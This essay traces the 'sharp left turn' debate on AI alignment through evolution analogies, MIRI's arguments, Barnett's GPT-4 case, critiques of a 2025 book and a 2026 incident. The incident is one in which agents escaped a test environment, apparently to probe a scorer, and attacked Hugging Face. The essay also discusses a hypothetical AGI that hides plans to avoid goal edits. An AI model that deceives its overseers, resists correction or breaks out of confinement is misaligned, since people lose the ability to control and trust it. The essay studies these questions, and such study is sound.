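In 2023 Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, disputed an assumption that Pope and Soares shared. He argued that evolution selects traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it selects them.

He gave the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale colour, 48 have one pale and one dark variant, and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. The pale variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, each original pale copy leaves 45 descendants on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5, and these averages are the variants' fitnesses. The breeder only wanted pale moths and never tried to increase either fitness.

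Sotala argued that the same calculation applies to selection by birds. Dark moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air improved. A biologist can say that selection favoured fitness throughout, but it favoured opposite colours at different times. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013), a paper on evolutionary theory, supports part of this view. It argues that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, so biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

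Sotala also doubted that contraception had broken an old link between sex and having children. Some foraging peoples have long limited their families by infanticide, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended that way. Foragers tend to have smaller families than farmers because children are a burden to foragers but can work on farms. Sotala argued that evolution gave people a desire for sex, a desire for children and many other desires, and that people have always weighed these against each other. He thought that if developers consistently trained an AI for one thing, it might stay closer to that than people have stayed to reproduction, though he warned against relying on the analogy.

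One commenter accepted most of the biology but denied that it affected the argument. The commenter argued that an AI could want tiny metal squiggles from the start and please people only because they could switch it off. If they lost that power, its behaviour would change even though its desire had stayed the same. Another commenter treated fitness as shorthand for a very long list of rules, such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is not". Selection had favoured that rule all along. This commenter thought the full list was too complex for organisms to hold, and expected training for human values to produce the simplest goal that fitted the training data.

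In response, Sotala accepted that a goal which produces good behaviour in one setting may not do so in another, and that nobody knows in advance how large the difference will be. He rejected the claim that human history shows that a catastrophic difference is the default. Soares's forecast depends on more than the claim Sotala accepted, and the biology in Sotala's essay does not support anything stronger.

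### Did evolution succeed?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judged evolution by its results and thought it irrelevant that people do not consciously seek fitness. He estimated that humans have over 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. He argued that a real failure would have looked like extinction, and that archaeologists would have found the ruins of intelligent species that had stopped reproducing. He knew of no such ruins, though he accepted that people could observe this history only because their own species had survived.

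Commenters replied that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not their total number. One described a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of which slightly reduces reproduction across the whole species. The gene spreads even if the species dies out. Another commenter, who doubted this measure, imagined a gene that reduces a population from a million to ten while increasing its own share to 100%. By this measure the gene is a perfect success, although most people would call the result a failure. Cannell replied that selection among larger groups works against genes that spread at their species' expense.

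Cannell's critics were right about how selection normally works within a species. People who choose to have fewer children than they could are reducing the share of their own genes. But the example of the shrinking population shows why share is an odd stand-in for what AI developers want, since developers would not welcome an AI that reached its target by destroying everything else. They could not take much comfort from Cannell's measure, the total number of copies, either. He had one surviving species and no known failures, so he could not estimate how often such a process goes wrong.

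The dispute also depends on whether humans kept or abandoned evolution's goal, a question biology may not be able to settle. If evolution has no goal, as Soares had conceded a year earlier, people can't have done either. The 2022 argument can still use the mechanism by which selection for results produces creatures with desires of their own, but calling human evolution a known case of failed alignment requires choosing a goal for evolution.

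### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

Byrnes tried to repair the comparison by imagining a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and inborn drives, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests a few groups in Africa, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

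Ev corresponds to the programmers of a future AI, human learning to the AI's training, and adult humans to the trained AI. This mapping avoids Pope's objection about two levels, because Ev designs the learning process and its rewards herself, as programmers do. It also avoids Sotala's objection, because Ev has a goal by definition.

When Ev returns, people still have the drives she gave them but act on them in ways she did not foresee. They eat ice cream, explore imaginary worlds in video games, and take drugs to change their appetite and attention. People caused this distribution shift themselves, through their own discoveries. Their ability to investigate the world carries over to the new conditions because experiments still expose false beliefs, but no such test corrects their desires.

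Byrnes concluded only that Ev would be surprised, and that programmers might be surprised too. He did not claim that she must be disappointed. If people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule, she might be pleased or horrified, depending on details of her goal that she had never needed to settle. His conclusion is weaker than Soares's prediction that alignment fails by default.

Byrnes also considered it important that Ev was absent for 100,000 years in the story, whereas developers can test, inspect and correct an AI as it works. The strongest case for optimism relies on this difference. In Byrnes's summary, Pope and Beren Millidge, who published "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities" in 2024, argue that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly plague can still object to making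 one. An AI could therefore learn human preferences about actions it cannot yet take, and could ask a person when it was unsure.

Byrnes thought both sides could be right under different conditions. If people stay involved at each step, they can clarify their wishes whenever the AI discovers a new option, but if the AI investigates and acts by itself for long periods, its motives must survive changes that nobody has reviewed. Millidge's point about preferences shows that an AI could *know* what people want in a new situation, but not that it would still be motivated to act on that knowledge. Byrnes was mostly pessimistic because he expected AI systems to work with considerable autonomy. His answer therefore depends on how people will use AI, which can't be learned from human prehistory.

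### Which older texts do these objections affect?

Several of the objections also apply to uses of evolution from before 2020.

| Objection | Older use it affects | Older use it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Culture caused the human leap | Yudkowsky's 2013 estimate of the returns on better brains; the leap on Arbital's page about daemons | The 2007 explanation of human desires |
| Selection shaped learning and rewards, but each person's values form during life | The comparison of evolution with gradient descent by Hubinger and colleagues | The 2007 explanation of human desires |
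| Fitness is a measure, not a target | The "single criterion" in "Thou Art Godshatter"; the claim on Arbital that human goals stopped tracking reproduction | The account of organisms by Tooby and Cosmides |
| Human numbers show that evolution succeeded | The same claim on Arbital | The claim that people do not consciously seek fitness |

The objection about culture is the oldest of these. Yudkowsky discussed a version of it in 2013, and Christiano raised a related doubt in 2018. Both the objection and Christiano's doubt weaken Soares's argument more than they weaken Yudkowsky's 2013 argument, which relied on self-improvement to produce the explosion.

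Sotala's objection concerns the earliest of the disputed claims, Yudkowsky's 2007 statement that evolution had one criterion, which broke into many desires. But the objection changes his description of evolution more than his explanation of those desires. Sotala's moth example fits well with the view of organisms that Yudkowsky had taken from Tooby and Cosmides.

Pope's objection about two levels applies mainly to the step from natural selection to gradient descent, which researchers added only after Yudkowsky's 2007 posts. Pope partly agreed with those posts, which blamed the invention of condoms on evolution's stupidity and expected a human engineer to avoid the mistake. Pope later expected the same of AI developers. Hubinger and colleagues had doubted in 2019 that the analogy would hold up under close examination, but Soares used it without that reservation.

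None of these objections refutes the contrast between beliefs and values in *Correlated coverage*. Yudkowsky's argument about values there did not depend on evolution, so part 4 of the 2022 argument could be correct even if part 6 is wrong.

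## 2020 to 2026: Was the argument changed to fit well-behaved language models?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Soares named the sharp left turn two years later. In between, language models began to give sensible answers to moral questions. Critics later suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares had changed their argument so that this behaviour would not count against it. Whether they did depends on the order of events and on which claim the behaviour tests, because the older texts make several claims about human values.

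### Language models and MIRI's writing before June 2022

In August 2020 Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and several colleagues released a large set of ethical questions for language models. They described the models' ability to predict people's moral judgements as promising but incomplete. In January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human ratings to follow instructions. In a note that June, Soares referred to findings that language models handle moral dilemmas as well as other questions.

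In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers argued about AI risk. For one conversation, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, drafted a summary of Yudkowsky's position. According to the summary, developers who keep selecting AI systems for impressive results will eventually get systems that plan well, but this selection does not determine what the plans are for. Survival and power are useful for almost any aim, so such a system would be dangerous by default. The summary includes the incentive to survive from part 5. It also includes half of part 4, the claim that nothing draws an AI's goals to the right place.

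Yudkowsky objected to Shah's phrase "main argument". He said he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other points if asked other questions. The absence of an idea from the conversations is therefore weak evidence that he lacked it in 2021. The conversations also came after GPT-3, so only texts from before mid-2020 can show that he didn't adapt his argument to language models.

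### Soares's notes on evidence

Soares discusses the moral results in two notes to his post. In the one that contains his comparison with chimpanzees and squirrels, he writes that anyone reassured by the results has misunderstood the problem. In the other, he answers an imaginary critic who calls his view unfalsifiable because he will keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy. Soares replies that the moral results are "not much evidence either way" and that he does not plan to ignore evidence. He is naming in advance some results that he would not count against his view, partly so that he can refer to the post "when people crow later and request an update".

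Soares already knew about some of these results, so to that extent he was explaining them, not predicting them. He did predict that later systems would improve on measures of alignment until the sharp left turn.

He also concedes, as an "inconvenient property" of his model, that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early warning he expects is evidence everyone has already seen.

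Even weak evidence has some effect. Suppose someone is 80% confident that alignment is hard. She thinks language models were certain to answer moral questions well if alignment is easy, and 90% likely to if it is hard. Bad answers would have made her certain that alignment is hard, so good answers must lower her confidence, here to about 78%. Ten such independent results would lower it to about 58%, so someone who dismisses each result as negligible can still be wrong about their combined effect. Soares could reply that results from weak systems are not independent, and that he would replace the 90% with a figure much closer to 100%.

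Soares lists a few things that could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. AI systems that pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn might also undermine it, though he only hopes that he will recognize those thresholds when he sees them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. The thresholds are the closest of these to an ordinary test, but Soares does not say what they are, so nobody else can tell whether the far more capable AI systems built since 2022 have met his condition.

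### The case for adaptation

The charge is strongest if it starts from older expectations about language. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the real problem of Friendly AI as one of communication, because no set of examples can fully show what "good" covers. Two years later, when someone suggested to him that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, he replied "Well said" and hoped to remember the line, as Matthew Barnett noted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett guessed that people at MIRI had expected AI to understand ordinary language only just before it became an AGI, too late to help with alignment. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

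Language models then learned many fuzzy human concepts while they were still poor at other tasks. In 2022 Soares treated that success as almost irrelevant and said the difficulty was keeping an AI aligned as its abilities spread. A critic can therefore point out that the earlier outlook did not fit what language models did, and that the later text, written after this was observed, specifically comments on it. We would expect the same record if the argument had been changed after the fact.

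Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that he always separated knowing what people value from caring about it. One reader of the 2008 post doubted this, arguing that if examples cannot teach an AI what "good" means, then the AI fails to care about goodness because it never learned it. On that reading, the argument changes if an AI does learn goodness from examples. A defender replied that timing matters most, since understanding helps only if the AI gains it while people can still shape its goals. The defender thought that the AIs of 2022 had surprised Yudkowsky with their grasp of complicated concepts, but doubted that they understood what people would value after long reflection.

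So an expectation about the order in which abilities would appear did fail, and the 2022 argument does not depend on it. The argument did change, but this does not show that part 7, the claim that early good behaviour is weak evidence, was new in 2022.

### The same claim before GPT-3

Yudkowsky had predicted misleading early good behaviour in his 2003 email and again in 2006 and 2008. Bensinger, replying to Barnett, quoted a later version that is closer to the case of language models. It comes from a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, about an AGI that programmers build to produce smiles.

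As in *Context disaster*, the AGI starts out helpful and later thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. After an upgrade, the AGI thinks of altering people's brains so that they release their own opiates. It can now also predict that the programmers would edit its goals if they saw this coming, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. Yudkowsky adds that the programmers may be excited, because "the AGI seems to be getting lots of new moral problems right".

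Four years before GPT-3, Yudkowsky had already singled out correct moral answers, not just good behaviour in general, as something that would wrongly reassure developers. His explanation differs from Soares's, however. The AGI in the talk gives reassuring answers because it is hiding a plan, while the systems in Soares's OpenMind story start to deceive people only after the turn. The talk therefore shows that Yudkowsky had already discounted this kind of evidence, though for an AI that was strategically aware of its makers. Soares's version doesn't require the models of 2022 to have been hiding plans.

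Soares himself had made the more general point in a paper on value learning, which Barnett dates to 2016. He wrote that a machine could be intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them, and supported this by comparing the machine to people who understand evolution and still use contraception. MIRI repeated the comparison in a research agenda that Barnett dates to 2017, and concluded that developers must deliberately build a system to pursue their intentions.

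These passages used contraception to support a conclusion about AI, which Yudkowsky had not done in 2007. They distinguish between understanding a goal and having it, but they do not predict a sudden leap or describe an AI that behaves well for years and then fails. They also show why good moral answers would not have impressed Soares in 2022, since he had already assumed that an advanced machine could give them.

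### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In autumn 2023, Barnett argued that the behaviour of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, should make people at MIRI somewhat more optimistic. His subject was *value specification*, the problem of obtaining an explicit function that measures how good an outcome is. He said he was not claiming that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values.

GPT-4 usually gives a reasonable answer when asked whether an action is right, and it tends to do what people mean rather than what they literally say. Barnett inferred that a later model, able to handle images and other kinds of input, could serve as an adequate "human value function". By "adequate" he meant about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. An AI could understand human values and still be useless for this purpose, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cares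 about human values, and he thought that getting an AI to care remained unsolved.

He then looked for evidence that MIRI had once expected specification to be hard. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building. The wish leaves out nearly everything that matters, including whether she gets out unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

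Barnett's best evidence was an Arbital page on deference. It describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return what people truly value. The page says such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", since a superintelligence would be good at working out the facts. It adds that by 2017 nobody had proposed a formal version that survived criticism.

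### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and they have no reliable way to get even something simple in there. He compared an accurate model of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, because both would help but neither was ever the obstacle.

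In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He denied that the essay claimed a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand, and noted that its main example does not involve an AI. One reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible that the essay was not a parable about AI. Both remarks can be partly true, because a parable about AI can still concern the goals an AI should have rather than its ability to predict.

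Soares recalled using "value learning" for the problem of getting an AI to act on human values. He also did not think GPT-4's judgements were in the right form to connect to a superintelligence. An answer that works for everyday questions may fail when a powerful system searches every possible outcome for the highest-scoring one.

Bensinger asked what a language model adds, since an AI could already consult a human. Someone else in the discussion objected that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good is also very short, and nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. One difference favours Barnett: developers can put millions of questions to a model during training, which they cannot do with a stranger on the phone. But the model's answers would then only be a better training signal, and part 4 already allows for an AI that gets a perfect training score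 and learns the wrong goal.

Bensinger conceded that GPT-4's success is some evidence about how complex human values are, although the model also learns many other very complicated things. He also conceded that the cauldron story might not be very useful, given how readers had interpreted it. After Barnett clarified his definition, Bensinger said that MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the problem.

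That last statement is hard to reconcile with the Arbital page. Barnett was right that people at MIRI had considered specification one of the difficulties. However, the function on the page takes a complete description of the universe and returns people's true values without error, while GPT-4 gives answers of roughly human quality about situations described in words. GPT-4 is progress towards the ideal function, which is all Barnett claimed.

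### What GPT-4 tests

Four separate questions ran together in the dispute.

| Question | Position before 2020 | Bearing of GPT-4's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Will a very capable AI understand human values? | Yudkowsky and Soares expected so | Agrees with them, but the ability arrived earlier than Yudkowsky and Bensinger expected |
| Can people obtain a usable function for judging outcomes? | Soares and Yudkowsky described difficulties | Suggests it is easier than they implied, up to roughly human quality |
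| Will an AI act on human values? | Soares and Yudkowsky thought this hard | Disputed, because good behaviour can have several causes |
| Will it still do so after a leap in capability? | Yudkowsky gave reasons for doubt | No direct evidence |

Barnett's argument is about the second question, and the sharp left turn is about the fourth. In the OpenMind story, Soares's fictional company already has most of what Barnett saw in GPT-4, and Soares predicts failure at the next step. Someone could therefore accept all of Barnett's evidence and still expect the turn, or reject it and expect no turn.

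The two claims do meet at item 22 of Yudkowsky's 2022 list, where he says that alignment has no simple core for training to find. Barnett accepted a commenter's summary of his answer in terms of information. Human values might take an enormous number of bits to write out in full, but if a trustworthy model can judge outcomes, the instruction "ask the model what is good" takes very few. Training would then have a much simpler target than Yudkowsky had supposed.

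Another commenter pointed out that a goal's length should be measured for a system that already has a detailed picture of the world. Such a system may have a concept of what people want, so its goal need only refer to that concept. But it will also have other concepts, such as what human raters approve of. Suppose referring to raters' approval takes 15 bits, referring to people's wishes takes 20, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal. If both goals score equally well in training, the wrong one, raters' approval, is 32 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and a different training process might make the better concept the shorter one, but a short description of the right goal helps only if no rival goal has a shorter one.

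The third question attracted the sharpest disagreement about evidence. A critic of MIRI asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences rather than sharing them, and what observation would distinguish the two. A reader more sympathetic to MIRI granted that language models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but saw the problem as making a powerful AI care *robustly*, so that it keeps caring in new situations and under much stronger optimization. This reader would see reason for optimism if developers could make a model that users cannot trick into breaking its rules, without filtering its input or output. That condition is much more usable than Soares's unnamed thresholds, though Soares did not adopt it.

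A year later Barnett restated his point without reference to MIRI. He recalled that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had imagined developers giving an AI a specific goal, perhaps as a formula in a programming language, and the AI following it so literally that the result was disastrous. Language models mostly carry out instructions as people intend them, so he thought that worry had been misguided for current systems. He also regretted his earlier wording. One reviewer called the original post important but "not well executed", because the discussion had made little progress on why some researchers find alignment hard and others find it fairly easy.

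### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined one of the book's central arguments in an essay. He disclosed that he was about to join the AI company Anthropic and had discussed some of the issues extensively with Soares.

As Carlsmith presents the argument, training gives an AI a messy set of strange drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour. In a more powerful system, or in unfamiliar situations, the same drives lead to catastrophe. Yudkowsky explained human desires in much the same way in 2007, with natural selection in the place of training. Carlsmith's account puts less weight on a sudden leap than Soares did in 2022. It rests mainly on the mismatch in goals and the claim that a superintelligence would optimize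 extremely hard for its goals.

Carlsmith thought current AI systems give some reason to doubt the first step. They learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from a vast amount of human writing, so those concepts are available when later training shapes their motives. He accepted that an AI can know what honesty is without being honest. But fairly simple training has produced behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new inputs, and he found this hard to reconcile with the view that AI minds are deeply alien.

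He also accused people who worry about alignment of using evidence selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved alarmingly in 2023, they took it as evidence that alignment is hard, but they did not take the scarcity of such episodes as evidence that it is easy. Carlsmith allows that someone can consistently treat neither kind of case as evidence and use the bad ones only as illustrations, but he argues that anyone who counts the bad cases as evidence should count the good ones too.

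This criticism applies more directly to some of Soares's readers than to Soares himself. In 2022 he said explicitly that he learned little from good moral answers. Anyone who says that must be equally careful with bad answers, because if an AI's conduct before the turn is weak evidence about its conduct afterwards, so is a chatbot's rudeness.

Carlsmith's main objection is that developers need only build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless future if it pursued them without limit, but he thinks such refusals can tolerate more error. An image classifier makes mistakes that no human would make, yet it can be reliable enough for practical use even on pictures unlike its training data. Similarly, an AI with odd motives might still reject every dangerous option it actually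 meets.

Carlsmith is less sure about much more capable systems. An AI with some long-term aims might look for a way to achieve them that its inhibitions do not cover, and strange motives are harder for people to predict. He shares the authors' alarm about relying on such minds once they are more intelligent than we are. He hopes instead that instruction-following will hold long enough for AIs of intermediate ability to do useful safety research. A sudden leap past that stage would remove the opportunity, so his disagreement with Soares still depends partly on part 1.

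Clara Collier described the same dependence in a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. The book claims that humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thought this relied on an unstated assumption that today's AIs are too unlike those that would exist after a rapid takeoff for present work to help. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disputed her reading in a long reply and denied that the book's case needs a rapid takeoff. Mechanize, a company that Barnett helped to found, complained in its essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" that Yudkowsky and Soares offer stories and analogies instead of testable predictions.

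### Old predictions and weak tests

The complaint about testability still applies even if Yudkowsky's predictions are as old as his defenders think. Suppose a forecaster announces in April that the weather will stay fine until a flood arrives in the autumn. When June is sunny, the date of her forecast shows that she didn't invent the fine spell to explain away the missing flood. But a neighbour who expects no flood at all also expected a sunny June, so the sunshine doesn't show which of them is right.

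The same applies to Yudkowsky's predictions from 2003 to 2016. They make it hard to argue that he and Soares began to discount good behaviour only when language models displayed it, but they do not turn that behaviour into evidence for a sharp left turn, because people who think alignment is fairly easy predicted it too.

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), as in his essay on evolution, Pope expected existing alignment techniques to keep working as models became more capable, with only ordinary engineering problems. This forecast can be tested on each new model. A model that lost its trained restraints as it became much more capable would count heavily against him. If no such model appears, Soares can say that the turn has not come yet. Pope's forecast is therefore easier to disprove, although that does not make Soares's less likely to be true.

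Soares offered one concrete prediction during the dispute with Barnett. He did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to come up with something like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" on their own when asked what a superintelligent machine should do. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to base an AI's aims on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares called the task only tangentially a test of the ability he cared about. It tests insight into values, and even a model that passed might not act on its own answer.

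A thought experiment from the wider debate shows how the two sides could at least agree on what would count as evidence. Somebody builds a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleans a room as its owner wishes, breaks no vases, respects ordinary moral norms and lets people switch it off. The person who proposed the experiment thought such a robot would solve a substantial part of what researchers had once called the problem, but doubted that everyone on LessWrong would agree. The robot would be surprising under the older stories about brooms and wishes, but under the 2022 argument it would be another success from before the turn. Anyone who held both views should therefore accept it as evidence against the older stories.

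### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* linked the incident to growing concern about the cybersecurity abilities of new models. That concern is about what the agents can do and does not depend on the sharp left turn argument.

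The newsletter *AI Radar #35* drew a conclusion closer to Soares's. Its writer called the incident the first clear demonstration of what happens "if alignment doesn't keep up with capabilities", and blamed the way OpenAI had trained a highly capable agent. That describes a gap between ability and alignment. Soares predicted more specifically that a system's seemingly sound alignment would fail just as its abilities extended far beyond its training.

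Some details in the newsletter make it uncertain whether the incident fits that prediction. OpenAI was using an evaluation called CyberGym to measure how well an unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and had removed the model's safeguards against offensive operations for the test. The attack therefore does not show that those safeguards would have failed if left in place. The model was also using the kind of skill the evaluation was meant to measure, so the incident is weak evidence of a leap into unfamiliar fields.

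The escape from the test environment is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had not asked for it and had built the environment to prevent it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported on 26 August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That fits what Carlsmith had observed before the incident, that most of the misconduct he knew of served goals people could recognize, such as completing an assigned task. He had yet to see a worrying case of an AI pursuing a truly alien aim, though he added that this could change quickly. An agent that breaks out of its confinement to improve a score is dangerous even without a hidden long-term goal. It is also a small example of part 5, since the agent pursued its task in spite of a restriction that people had placed on it.
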